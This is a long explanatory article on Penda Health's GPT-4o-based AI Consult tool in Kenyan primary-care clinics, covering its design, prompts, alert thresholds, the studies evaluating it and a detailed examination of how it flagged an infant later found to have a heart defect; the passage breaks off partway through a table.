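# What AI Consult caught and missed in Kenyan clinics, including an infant's heart defect

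## The clinics, the clinicians and the sources of the cases

AI Consult is a program that reads a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and warns of possible errors. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built it around GPT-4o, a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to instructions) from the American firm OpenAI. Some months before July 2026, Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. An alert from AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect, a structural fault present from birth.

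Joseph Kim reported the case for NPR, the American public radio network, on 23 July 2026 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. How much anyone can conclude from it depends partly on Njeri's job, what help she would otherwise have had, and who has recorded the visits that went differently.

### Penda Health and its clinical officers

Penda opened in 2012 as a for-profit social enterprise. Fifteen of its clinics are in Nairobi County and one is in neighbouring Kiambu. Each is open day and night and has a laboratory and a pharmacy. Most are in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, and many patients come from informal settlements. Patients range from two-day-old babies to the elderly, and about a quarter of the visits in early 2025 were by children aged four or younger.

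In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) counted 87,931 visits across the clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025, or about 1,110 a day.

Clinical officers handle most of these visits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) puts the supply of doctors in sub-Saharan Africa at roughly 0.3 per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers fill much of the gap. They usually study for three years for a diploma, then complete a year's supervised internship. Under the *Clinical Officers (Training, Registration and Licensing) Act*, published by Kenya Law, a licensed officer may examine patients, diagnose them, order laboratory tests and scans, prescribe treatment and carry out procedures within the scope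 of that training. Kim compares the role to that of a nurse practitioner, who also sees patients alone.

Njeri told Kim that patients come in with widely varying complaints and that her team sometimes sees five or six people in an hour. Agweyu and colleagues measured a median consultation of 11 minutes in the same clinics, so one officer working without a break could see that many. Those are presumably busy hours, since the 16 clinics are open around the clock and together receive 1,110 visits a day, or about three an hour each.

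Specialists are often not on hand. Before AI Consult, a clinical officer in doubt could walk to another consulting room and ask a colleague, which one clinician said "used to happen a lot" (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). In clinics staffed mostly by clinical officers, that colleague will usually have the same training. Officers also have to be in doubt before they ask, and Njeri said she was not.

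Wide scope, short training and little backup make mistakes more likely. Korom and colleagues cite studies from across Kenya's health system that found that missed second illnesses, unnecessary antibiotics and late diagnoses were common. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan doctors read the records of 1,469 Penda visits from July to September 2024. The doctors found a safety concern in 37% of the notes as written before any advice from the software. In 9% of all the visits, they judged the possible harm severe or life-threatening. The clinicians had chosen to ask for advice in all 1,469 visits, so these cases may have been harder than average. But Penda audits its clinicians regularly and is better equipped than most Kenyan clinics, and there is no reason to think that the notes elsewhere are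 better.

### From fixed reminders to a check on every visit

Penda had been trying to catch such errors with software for years before AI Consult. In 2017 it introduced an electronic medical record (EMR), in which clinicians type the patient's complaint, the examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the drugs. The tools it has added since, including AI Consult, depend on what clinicians type there.

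The first attempt, in 2019 and 2020, was a set of reminders inside the EMR for some common conditions. They ran on decision trees, chains of if-then rules that people write in advance. Within 12 months, Penda's adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Korom and colleagues credit both the reminders and other quality work that Penda did at the same time, so the software's share of the gain is unknown. But a decision tree covers only the situations its writers foresaw, and officers still took incomplete histories and made wrong diagnoses in the many conditions for which Penda had no tree.

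After the release of ChatGPT, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, saw a use for language models, which can comment on almost any set of notes. Version 1 of AI Consult went into the EMR in February 2024. To use it, a clinician clicked a button, chose the kind of advice wanted, and read the model's reply in a text box. Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases and scored the replies from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Sixty-four got a 5, 21 got a 4 and 14 got a neutral 3; the notes in the remaining case were too sparse to judge. The team found no harmful advice, but the panel that later read the 1,469 visits found some.

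Clinicians had to click to see version 1's replies, and Korom and colleagues report that they used it in about 60% of visits. That figure may be too high. Obong'o and colleagues examined the system's logs for February to September 2024 and found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47%, averaging 22% over the whole period. Korom and colleagues give no date for their figure, so it could reflect the last months of 2024, after those logs end. Seven of the 16 clinics had already passed 60% in September.

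OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives two reasons why clinicians did not ask for help: they had to request it themselves, and doing so interrupted the visit. Staff interviewed by Obong'o and colleagues said that slow or broken internet connections delayed the replies, and that the advice sometimes named drugs that were not available in Kenya or tests that the clinics did not commonly do. Some clinicians used the button for complicated cases but not for those that looked familiar.

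That last habit is probably the most serious problem for a tool that waits for a question, because the tool then misses the visits in which the clinician is confident but wrong. Njeri thought the boy had a cold, so with version 1 she would have had little reason to click.

Clinicians also often did not act on good advice. Penda's reviewers noted many such cases in their audit. In the larger review of version 1, Agweyu and colleagues counted 362 of 1,469 visits, about a quarter, in which the model gave helpful guidance on a risk in the notes and the clinician did not act on it.

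Penda rebuilt the tool to address both problems. Version 2, in use since January 2025, runs in the background of every visit, so clinicians don't have to request it. It checks the notes at several points as the clinician types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious the possible error is. Clinicians can ignore the signal. Penda first gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and both large studies of the tool are of this version.

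### Who recorded the cases, and who paid

Korom and colleagues published the first of these studies in July 2025. It compares 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at the 15 clinics in Nairobi County, between 30 January and 18 April 2025. (The two groups in the paper's table add up to only 39,579. The table gives 20,589 visits for the group with AI Consult where OpenAI gives 20,859, so one of those counts probably has two digits swapped. The difference doesn't affect anything important.) Of the 18 authors, ten worked at Penda, which made the tool, seven at OpenAI, which sells the model inside it, and one for Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and the writing, and selected the doctors who graded the visits, although those doctors did not know which clinicians had the tool. It had also advised Penda on developing AI Consult further. Korom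 and colleagues were open about these ties, which don't make the numbers wrong but are a reason to want a second study by researchers outside both companies.

In March 2025, with the rollout still under way, PATH (2025), a global health nonprofit, announced the second study, a randomized trial in Penda's clinics. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. A statistician had randomly assigned the officers to work with or without AI Consult. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026. PATH was the trial's sponsor, responsible for its conduct, and the Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

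Agweyu, the lead author, works at a Kenyan research programme of the Kenya Medical Research Institute and Wellcome. Three of the 15 authors are from Penda, and two of them, Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, also led the 2025 rollout study and hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance while Penda was developing the tool. Neither OpenAI nor the Gates Foundation helped design, analyse or write up the trial. The trial was therefore more independent of the tool's makers than the rollout study was, though not fully independent.

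Kim's report for NPR appeared four weeks after the trial and is mainly about it. The Gates Foundation also gives money to NPR's global health team, which the report discloses, adding that NPR alone is responsible for the content. Kim spoke to Njeri, to Bilal Mateen, who is a co-author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, and to two researchers not involved in the trial. One of those two warned that AI systems can give bad advice and cause grave errors.

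The three sources differ greatly in how fully they cover individual patients. Kim describes one patient in detail, the boy with the heart defect. The trial paper reports its patients almost entirely as totals and leaves the list of adverse events to a separate online repository. The other documented cases from version 2 come from the 2025 rollout study. Korom and colleagues picked some of these to illustrate what the alerts do, and authors tend to illustrate a tool with cases in which it worked. Others began as patient safety reports, which Penda's staff can file when a patient has come to harm or might have, so these cases are more likely to show the tool's failures. There were 12 such reports during the study, seven from the group with AI Consult and five from the group without it.

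The review of version 1 by Agweyu and colleagues contains a few more examples, most only a sentence or two long. In one, a clinician followed bad advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. These examples are a useful check on the other cases, though they differ in that every clinician had asked for the advice.

Neither study included the boy. The rollout study ended in April 2025 and the trial enrolled its last patient that July, but Njeri saw him "a few months" before July 2026. No panel of doctors graded his visit, and the public record of his case consists of what Njeri told Kim.

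## How a patient's notes become an alert

Version 2 of AI Consult runs inside Easy Clinic, Penda's cloud-based electronic medical record system. A check starts whenever the clinician types in one of five parts of the record and then clicks elsewhere. Easy Clinic sends the current record to GPT-4o over the internet, and the reply appears a few seconds later as a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

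### One visit, five checks

Korom and colleagues published the record of an ordinary visit in which the tool did not flag the diagnosis. A 16-year-old came in after a day of throat pain, chills, fever and headache. The clinician entered the vital signs, including a temperature of 38.3 °C and a pulse of 112, and then the complaint. The first check started when the clinician left the complaint field. The clinician then typed the history and the examination, which had found a discharge on the tonsils, and the second check started when the clinician left those notes. Ordering a streptococcus test started the third check, and entering a diagnosis of strep throat started the fourth.

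The published reply is to the diagnosis. It was green, with the explanation that the diagnosis fitted the symptoms and the positive test, and it suggested penicillin or amoxicillin. Once a clinician enters a drug, a fifth check compares the treatment with everything entered above it.

Each check includes everything in the earlier ones, plus whatever the clinician has just added. The examples below come from Penda's instructions to the model.

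| Check | What it adds | Example of yellow | Example of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and complaint | Age, sex, pregnancy if recorded, vital signs, complaint | Some essential vital signs missing | All vital signs missing |
| Clinical notes | History and examination | Fever and headache, with no mention of neck stiffness | Possible appendicitis, with no examination of the abdomen |
| Tests | Tests ordered and any results | A pale patient with no blood count ordered | Severe chest pain with no heart or lung tests |
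| Diagnosis | The clinician's diagnosis | Appendicitis that is plausible but unconfirmed | A kidney infection recorded as a simple bladder infection |
| Treatment | Drugs and referrals | A cough syrup of doubtful value | An antibiotic for a confirmed viral illness |

Taken literally, these instructions could have triggered a yellow alert for the 16-year-old a few minutes before the green one, because the patient had a fever and a headache and the notes included nothing about neck stiffness or sensitivity to light. GPT-4o receives the vital signs at all five checks, so any of them could produce a warning about a raised heart rate like the one that triggered the infant's yellow alert, which NPR described.

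During the rollout, clinicians with the tool received 155,450 replies in about 20,600 visits, or seven to eight per visit. The number is higher than five because a clinician who goes back and edits a field starts another check. Each check is a new conversation with GPT-4o, with one message containing Penda's standing instructions and another containing the patient's data, so the model has no record of its earlier advice. That may explain why one clinician complained in Penda's survey that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

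To keep names, contact details and national identity numbers from leaving the clinic, Penda strips them from the data and trains its clinicians not to type them into the notes. When its data team reviewed the notes for the rollout study, it still found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000, so a few may have reached OpenAI's servers.

### What Penda tells the model

Penda wrote plain-English instructions, or prompts, for a general model, GPT-4o, instead of training its own medical model. Korom and colleagues published all five prompts, one for each check, in an appendix. Every prompt begins by telling GPT-4o that it is "an advanced Clinical Decision Support System" inside an EMR. The prompts also describe the setting as primary or urgent care in Nairobi, staffed by clinical officers.

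The meanings of the three colours differ from check to check. At the treatment check, red means that the plan includes an unsafe or unnecessary drug, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, or that it leaves out a drug or referral the patient clearly needs. Yellow means that the plan is safe but could be better, for example because it uses an acceptable drug that is not the usual first choice. At the diagnosis check, Penda also uses yellow when the notes fit a serious illness that an outpatient clinic cannot confirm, and the advice should then be to test further or refer the patient.

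Most of the local medical guidance is in the treatment prompt. Penda copied the fluid volumes for children under five with diarrhoea from international guidelines. For example, a child with some dehydration should get 75 ml of rehydration solution per kilogram over four hours, and a child with none should get 10 ml per kilogram after each loose stool. All children under five with diarrhoea should also get zinc. For urinary infections in adults, Penda tells the model to accept nitrofurantoin or a cephalosporin as the first choice but not cotrimoxazole, which Kenya uses in managing tuberculosis. The other prompts contain more general local advice. The model should consider local disease patterns without suspecting tropical diseases too readily, and should not fault a clinician for omitting a test that only a hospital would do.

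Penda seems to have added some lines to fix mistakes that came up in testing. In one, it explains that Zefcolin is a brand of cough syrup and not, as the name might suggest, a cephalosporin antibiotic. In another, it warns that the complaint field automatically includes the words "Severity and duration: Not recorded", and tells the model to look for those details in the notes. In the prompt for clinical notes, Penda says three times that missing laboratory results are not a fault, since the patient has usually not had any tests yet.

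Each prompt then gives at least one worked example for every colour. Each example pairs a short description of a patient with the reply Penda expects, and the model tends to imitate these examples. (Engineers call this few-shot prompting.) In one red example, a 45-year-old woman has severe chest pain spreading to her left arm, but the clinician has ordered only a stool test. The expected reply is to cancel the stool test and order a heart tracing, blood tests for heart damage or a scan.

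Penda also requires the model to reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. Each reply must contain one severity, one reason and one action. Easy Clinic can use the severity to choose between the tick, the bell and the pop-up, and the clinician reads the reason and the action.

### How people set the line between yellow and red

GPT-4o has no setting for strictness, so to make the alerts more or less frequent, Penda's staff had to rewrite the definitions and examples in the prompts, try them on visits, and check the results. Penda's clinical and IT teams did this before the launch, which included trying to make the tool fail, and kept revising the prompts during the first month of the rollout. Some alerts from February 2025 therefore came from earlier versions of the prompts than those from March and April.

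Penda was strictest about vital signs. Korom and colleagues explain that clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis, so Penda added worked examples to make sure that missing ones would produce a red alert. The published prompt is a little milder than that, because a record is red if it has no vital signs but usually yellow if it lacks only some of them.

In early tests, the model repeatedly returned red alerts because some part of the patient's history was missing. The requests for more history were reasonable, but to satisfy them all, clinicians would have had to change how they document visits more than Penda thought realistic. Penda relaxed the rule for histories, and the published prompt now includes an instruction not to return red over side issues, such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat. However, a detail that seems like a side issue in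 the notes will sometimes matter, and its absence will then produce at most a yellow bell, which the clinician can leave unopened.

Clinicians' complaints led to other changes. OpenAI reports that during the first month the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda does not routinely measure blood pressure in children. The published prompt includes an instruction not to expect a reading for children under 12. Penda also stopped the tool from requesting history details its clinicians don't normally collect and tests its clinics don't have.

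A red alert can mean that the clinician left out a diagnosis, even if the patient is in no immediate danger. Penda's diagnosis prompt gives the example of a patient with a cough whose blood count shows anaemia, a shortage of healthy red cells or of the haemoglobin in them. The clinician has diagnosed bronchitis, which may well be correct, but Penda wants a red alert until the clinician adds anaemia to the diagnoses. The same rule applies to malnutrition in children. Few adults with a cough and mild anaemia need urgent treatment for the anaemia. Penda presumably chose red because clinicians often treat the complaint and overlook the other finding, and a pop-up is hard to overlook. Any count of red alerts will therefore include both emergencies and omissions that could wait a week.

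The prompts don't include normal pulse rates by age or a haemoglobin threshold for anaemia, so GPT-4o has to rely on its training for both. This sometimes caused errors in version 1. In their review of that version, Agweyu and colleagues found that the model had flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level and readings there are lower. The published prompts for version 2 don't mention altitude either.

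### Where the instructions conflict

Many rounds of editing have left some contradictions. Penda's prompt for vital signs lists a breathing complaint without a recorded respiratory rate or oxygen level as yellow, but later, under the principles for respiratory rate, the same omission "triggers Red". The expected reply is also red in a worked example about a four-year-old with a cough, difficulty breathing and no recorded respiratory rate. Because a rule and an example both support red, GPT-4o probably returns red more often, but it could follow either instruction.

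Penda's instructions on arm circumference, a quick measurement for malnutrition, are also inconsistent. For children between six months and five years, the prompt for vital signs describes it as recommended but not mandatory. But in a worked example, a four-year-old with stomach pain gets a yellow alert because the measurement is missing, even though the clinician recorded the child's weight and height. In the prompt for clinical notes, weight and height are enough, so a clinician could get a yellow alert at the first check for leaving out a measurement that the second check doesn't require.

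The conflict over arm circumference affects only an optional alert. The one over breathing is more serious because it affects whether a clinician has to stop and look. Two clinicians who leave out the same measurement might get different alerts because they worded the complaint slightly differently. The breathing conflict could also affect the figures for visits left in red, which Penda used to judge how well clinicians were responding.

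### Getting the alert to the clinician in time

Penda first planned to run the checks only when a patient moved to another room, such as the laboratory or the pharmacy. In tests, this was too late because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it because of an alert was awkward. If a check runs too early, the model flags gaps in half-finished notes that the clinician was about to fill. After several attempts, Penda chose to run the checks when the clinician leaves a field in the notes.

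AI Consult can only alert clinicians in time if they type their notes during the visit. Some were used to writing them afterwards, so a patient could have collected the drugs before the tool had checked the prescription. Penda coached these clinicians to write as they went and to let the check run before they took the next step.

The choice of trigger also caused a fault, which Penda's testers caught before the launch. If a red alert about vital signs appeared while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes, acknowledging it sent the unfinished notes to GPT-4o to be checked. GPT-4o could then return another red alert because the notes were incomplete, and acknowledging that one started another check. Engineers stopped the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a check.

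The first design had only red pop-ups for serious problems. Penda added the yellow bell because many useful suggestions did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited, unable to tell whether the notes were fine or the reply was still on its way.

In February 2025, Penda staff sat in with clinicians at every clinic and saw that many alerts were arriving late. The delay grew sharply as the clinics sent more requests at once, a load that tests before the launch had not reproduced. Penda's engineers rewrote parts of the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. In the survey at the end of the rollout, one clinician still asked for faster responses and for red alerts to appear before the others.

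Penda also chose GPT-4o for its speed, because it believed good advice is of little use once the patient has left. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, do better on difficult medical questions. Putting speed first seems right for a sore throat. But the tool handles every visit the same way, and a slower, better answer might be worth the wait in the rare complicated case.

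### Shadow mode

Penda also built a shadow mode, in which Easy Clinic sends the notes to GPT-4o at the usual points and stores the replies but shows the clinician nothing. During the rollout, the tool ran in this mode for clinicians in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues could therefore compare how often these clinicians would have received a red alert with how often the other clinicians did receive one.

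Shadow mode also makes it possible to look up what the tool would have shown for a patient who came to harm. A stored alert is good evidence that GPT-4o identified a problem from the notes the clinician typed. It is much weaker evidence that the patient would have done better with the tool switched on, because the clinician might have dismissed the alert. The stored replies to later checks are also a less reliable guide, because a clinician who had acted on an early alert would have written different notes afterwards.

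In the randomized trial, Penda used each clinician's login to disable the tool for the comparison group. A configuration error briefly gave some of that group access, and Agweyu and colleagues recorded 45 resulting protocol breaches.

### The model and its settings

The two large studies used different releases of GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that the rollout used the August 2024 release. Agweyu and colleagues report that the trial used the May 2025 release, although they enrolled their first patients on 22 April. Either Penda changed models a few weeks into the trial or the date is slightly wrong. Agweyu and colleagues describe the rest of the tool as almost identical to the one in the rollout.

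The trial ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and higher values make the wording more varied. At 0.1, the same notes should nearly always get much the same reply, but that reply could still be wrong, and two patients whose notes differ slightly could still get different colours. Another setting, top-p, was 1.0, which put no further limit on the model's choice of words. Replies could be up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) long. That is roughly 750 words, far more than a colour, a reason and an action normally need.

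Agweyu and colleagues report that the model cost $0.04 per patient. With version 1, each request a clinician made cost about half a cent. If the trial had as many checks per visit as the rollout, each version 2 check cost about the same as a version 1 request, and the difference between the two figures comes almost entirely from the number of checks per visit.

It is unclear whether Penda has replaced GPT-4o since the trial. It could do so without rebuilding AI Consult, which consists of prompts for a general model, and Korom and colleagues say that Penda can substitute any other. Penda already had a good reason to switch in July 2025, when OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions. But Penda had adjusted the wording of its prompts to GPT-4o, and a different model might give red alerts where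 GPT-4o gave yellow ones, or the reverse, so Penda would have to test the thresholds again. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results hold only for the version they tested, so it would be uncertain how far the trial applies to a new version, even one with a better model.

### What the tool cannot check

GPT-4o has only what the clinician types, and so would a newer model. It cannot examine the patient or see that a child looks ill. If a clinician writes that the heart sounds are normal without having listened properly, the model cannot detect that. It can point out a contradiction within the record, such as "no fever" beside a temperature of 40 °C, or a missing examination that the complaint calls for. The data that Penda lists for each check include no notes from earlier visits, so the model can consider a previous illness only if the clinician mentions it again.

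Typed notes are also easy to misread. Clinicians in a hurry write "2/7" for two days and "dib" for difficulty in breathing. In one version 1 visit that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, the model took "FGC", short for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. They found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of the 1,469 replies, and misread abbreviations and drug names were the most common kind that they could identify. The published prompts for version 2 do not include a list of local abbreviations.

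Each check returns only one verdict. If a record has a serious problem and a minor one, Penda instructs the model to return only red. In one worked example, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has a headache, blurred vision and a blood pressure of 170/110, and her oxygen level and respiratory rate are missing. The expected reply addresses the blood pressure and doesn't mention the missing measurements. The blood pressure is the right priority, and the reason and action can run to several sentences if two problems are related. But an unrelated second problem may not come up until the clinician has corrected the first and left the field again, which starts a new check. If the clinician acknowledges the red alert and changes nothing, the second problem may never come up.

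The division into five checks creates another gap. The treatment check mainly tests whether the drugs suit the recorded diagnosis, so it can pass drugs that are right for a wrong diagnosis. The diagnosis check is meant to catch this error, but the model can only compare the diagnosis with the notes. A clinician who settled on the wrong illness early may not have asked the questions or done the examination that would count against it. In that case, the tool is most likely to help through an earlier alert, on the vital signs or the notes, that prompts the clinician to question or examine the patient again.

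## The infant with the heart defect

Njeri thought the four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose were from a cold. Then a yellow alert appeared on her computer, flagging his raised heart rate and recommending a heart check. With her stethoscope, she heard a heart murmur, which can be a sign of a defect. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started him on medication. He may also need surgery, according to Kim's report, which Michigan Public carried.

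AI Consult drew attention to the boy's pulse. Someone at the clinic had already counted it and typed it into the record, so Njeri could have noticed it herself. She then found the murmur by listening to his heart, and the specialist, not AI Consult, diagnosed the defect. GPT-4o had no recording of the boy's heart, and nothing in Kim's account suggests that the alert mentioned a defect.

### What a fast pulse means at four months

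Babies' hearts beat much faster than adults'. *Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database* (Sepanski, Godambe and Zaritsky, 2018) analysed the first pulse readings from 1.2 million visits by children to 169 American emergency departments. The median was 145 beats a minute at four months and 84 at age 17. A quarter of the four-month-olds had a pulse above 159, a tenth above 172, and one in 20 above 181.

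These infants were ill enough for someone to bring them to an emergency department, and many were presumably feverish or crying. Sepanski and colleagues left out children who were admitted to hospital and those with known chronic heart disease, but they did not adjust for temperature. A calm, healthy four-month-old would probably have a slower pulse than their figures suggest. *Distribution of Pediatric Vital Signs in the Emergency Department* (Bae, Kim and Lee, 2020), a Korean study, dealt with fever by including only children with a normal temperature, and still had about 1.45 million heart rates.

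A common estimate is that fever raises an infant's pulse by about 10 beats a minute for each degree Celsius. A baby with a healthy heart and a usual pulse of 145 would therefore have a pulse of about 165 at 39 °C, two degrees above normal. That is faster than the pulse of three quarters of the four-month-olds in the American data.

Measurements before and after treatment for fever suggest an even larger effect. In *Heart rate and respiratory rate in predicting risk of serious bacterial infection*, researchers measured the pulses of 715 feverish children before and after their temperatures came down. Among infants from three months to just under a year, the median pulse fell from 168 to 147 beats per minute. The median temperature of the whole group fell by 1.1 °C, so the infants' pulses dropped by about 19 beats per minute for each degree. Some of that drop may have come from babies calming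 down.

A fast pulse in a feverish infant is therefore weak evidence of a heart problem. The strength of the evidence depends on the boy's pulse and temperature, and Kim gives neither. A pulse of 165 at 39 °C would be ordinary, but 200 at 38 °C would worry most clinicians.

Some heart defects raise the pulse. One of the most common is a hole in the wall between the heart's two lower chambers. The left chamber pumps at a higher pressure than the right, so some of the blood that should go to the body passes through the hole and returns to the lungs. The heart then has to pump that blood again. A baby's heart cannot push out much more blood with each beat, so it beats faster.

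Symptoms can take weeks or months to appear. Pressure in the lungs is high at birth, and as it gradually falls, more blood goes through the hole. A baby with a large hole can therefore seem well as a newborn and later start to breathe fast, sweat during feeds and gain weight slowly. A small hole may cause none of these symptoms and leave the pulse normal.

Kim does not name the boy's defect. Doctors often prescribe medicines for a defect when the heart is struggling with the extra work, so the specialist's treatment suggests this was more than a trivial hole. If so, the defect may have contributed to the fast pulse. But the fever alone could also have caused the fast pulse, in which case the alert led Njeri to the defect by luck.

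The whoosh was not conclusive either. A murmur is the sound of turbulent blood flow, which can also occur in a normal heart. By common estimates, at least half of all children have a harmless murmur at some point. Fever makes these murmurs louder because the heart pumps more blood, so they are hard to judge in a feverish child. Loudness is also a poor measure of severity, since a small hole can make more noise than a large one. Still, a murmur is more likely to come from a defect in a young infant than in a school-age child, and Njeri was right to refer him.

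The usual way to tell the two apart is an ultrasound scan of the heart. Penda's clinics have ultrasound machines, but the equipment list that Korom and colleagues gave to the doctors grading visits mentions only abdominal and linear probes, which are not designed for scanning hearts. Seeing a paediatrician or other specialist also requires a referral. Njeri could listen to the infant's heart with a stethoscope, but anything further had to be done elsewhere.

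### Matching the alert to Penda's instructions

A yellow response to a raised pulse in a baby with a stuffy nose fits Penda's published prompts. At the check on vital signs, Penda tells GPT-4o to return yellow for a borderline measurement or a mild abnormality that needs follow-up, and red for a potential emergency.

It is less clear why the model classified the pulse as raised, since the prompts don't give normal pulse rates and the model had to rely on its general training. Penda's worked examples would not have helped much, because the youngest patient in them is two years old.

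Medical sources differ on how fast a pulse is normal for an infant. A common textbook limit for babies under a year is 160, whereas the 95th centile for four-month-olds in the American data is 181. A pulse of 170 would put the boy above the first and below the second. GPT-4o receives the temperature in the same message as the pulse, but the prompts contain no instruction to allow for fever. The model may do so anyway, for all patients or only some. In their review of version 1, Agweyu and colleagues found that eight of 1,469 replies misinterpreted a measurement.

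Software can do better than a fixed limit. Sepanski and colleagues describe an emergency-department screening tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that adjusted children's heart and breathing rates for temperature. Nearly half of its alerts were correct, almost three times the proportion with the standard criteria, and it missed no more cases than they did. Penda could try something similar by adding a short table of pulse rates by age and temperature to its prompt, but it would need to test how this changes the number of alerts.

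Kim writes that a yellow box "pops up", but Korom and colleagues describe version 2 as showing a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore. In their published screenshots, a yellow box opens once the clinician clicks the bell, and Kim explains elsewhere in the report that yellow means "click me". Most likely Njeri saw the bell and clicked it, and Kim described the two steps as one. Penda could also have changed the design since 2025. If Njeri did have to click, the boy's diagnosis depended on a busy clinician opening an optional message about a patient who seemed to have a cold.

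Two of the five checks could have produced the advice. The first runs on the vital signs and the complaint, usually before the clinician has written up an examination. The second runs on the history and examination notes, and is partly meant to point out missing examinations. The tool deserves more credit if the alert came from the second check, because Njeri had probably already finished her notes without listening to the heart. If it came from the first, she may not have examined the boy yet, and might have listened to his heart a few minutes later anyway.

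### Would she have missed it?

"That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri told Kim, and the child "would have just gone home". She knows her own habits best, and it takes some honesty for a clinician to tell a reporter that she nearly missed a heart defect.

Penda's expectations of its clinicians also support her. Korom and colleagues told their graders that for a patient with normal vital signs and a typical cold, the examination may be limited to the throat, neck and respiratory system. The boy's pulse was apparently abnormal, but a clinician who had overlooked that would have had no obvious reason to examine him further. The graders also found that clinicians often leave out necessary examinations. Clinicians without AI Consult recorded no examination of a relevant part of the body in 45.2% of graded visits, compared with 34.3% for clinicians with it.

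One published note shows how easily this can happen. A 17-month-old with diarrhoea had a pulse of 159 and no fever. That pulse is a little above the 75th centile for the age in the American data, so it is not alarming, but the clinician recorded no heart examination. The published alert was about a drug and did not mention the pulse.

Other notes make a miss seem less certain. Korom and colleagues published six sample notes, and three of them record that the clinician listened to the heart and heard no murmur. Those three patients had come in with vomiting, a cough and vaginal itching. The patient with the cough was 26 and had, in effect, been diagnosed with a cold. These clinicians were apparently checking the heart routinely.

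Those three notes may overstate how carefully Penda's clinicians listen to the heart. Two describe the patient's general condition and heart sounds in nearly identical words, which looks like a stock phrase. Clinicians who type the same normal findings for every patient may not have checked each one. Six notes chosen to illustrate the tool are also a very small sample. Still, they show that listening to the heart during an ordinary visit is not unusual at Penda.

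Njeri might also have heard the murmur by accident. When a feverish baby has a blocked nose, clinicians often listen to the chest for signs of pneumonia, and they can hear a loud murmur over the lungs. But they can also easily miss it while concentrating on the breathing of a crying, congested baby.

Njeri gave her account months later, when she knew that the boy had a heart defect. People who know how a case ended tend to remember the decisive moment as more decisive than it was. Her certainty is therefore weaker evidence than a note written at the time would be, though that is no reason to think she is wrong about the visit.

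Even if he had gone home that day, someone would probably have found the defect eventually. A baby who needs heart medication is likely to return to a clinic with symptoms, or with one of the many colds children get. Penda also offers routine well-baby visits. Kenyan infants receive vaccines at 6, 10 and 14 weeks and a measles vaccine at nine months, although a vaccination visit may not include a careful heart exam. The boy was old enough to have had the first three of these visits, and either nobody heard a murmur then or nobody acted on it.

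The alert most plausibly brought the diagnosis forward by weeks or months. How much that matters depends on the size of the hole. The extra blood flow from a large hole can stunt a baby's growth, cause repeated chest infections and, over a longer period, permanently damage the vessels of the lungs, so surgeons often close it in the first year. Many small holes close without treatment, and a delay of a few months in finding one does no harm.

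Kim's report leaves out facts needed to settle the question, including the boy's pulse and temperature, the wording of Njeri's notes, the type and size of the defect, the version of the model, what has happened to the boy since the referral, and any account from the specialist or the family. Penda should be able to supply some of this, because its clinical leaders can see what the model received, what it replied and what the clinician finally wrote. If the notes show a completed examination with no mention of the heart, followed by the alert and then a murmur, Njeri's claim would be much stronger.

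### How many babies for one defect

Even if the alert did everything Njeri credits it with, it could still be a bad alert if it went off for almost every feverish baby. A rough calculation shows how many unnecessary checks there might be for each such catch.

A commonly quoted round figure is that 1 in 100 babies is born with a heart defect, counting many small holes. If that rate holds among 10,000 feverish four-month-olds, and half of the defects are still undiagnosed at that age, 50 of the babies have a defect that nobody has found. The half is a guess, and the true share in Nairobi could be well above or below it.

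Among the feverish infants measured, a quarter of those aged three months to a year had a pulse above 177 before their temperatures came down. About two thirds were above 160, the textbook limit. A tool that uses the textbook limit would therefore flag most feverish babies.

The remaining numbers in the example are also guesses. Suppose undiagnosed defects make a fast pulse somewhat more likely, so that 40% of affected babies have a pulse above 177 and 80% have one above 160. Suppose a clinician who listens hears a murmur in 80% of babies with a defect, and a harmless one in 10% of the others. Suppose also that clinicians open every alert and follow its advice, which is a generous assumption.

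| | Alert above 177 | Alert above 160 | No alert: listen to every feverish baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies whose hearts the clinician checks | 2,500 | 6,700 | 10,000 |
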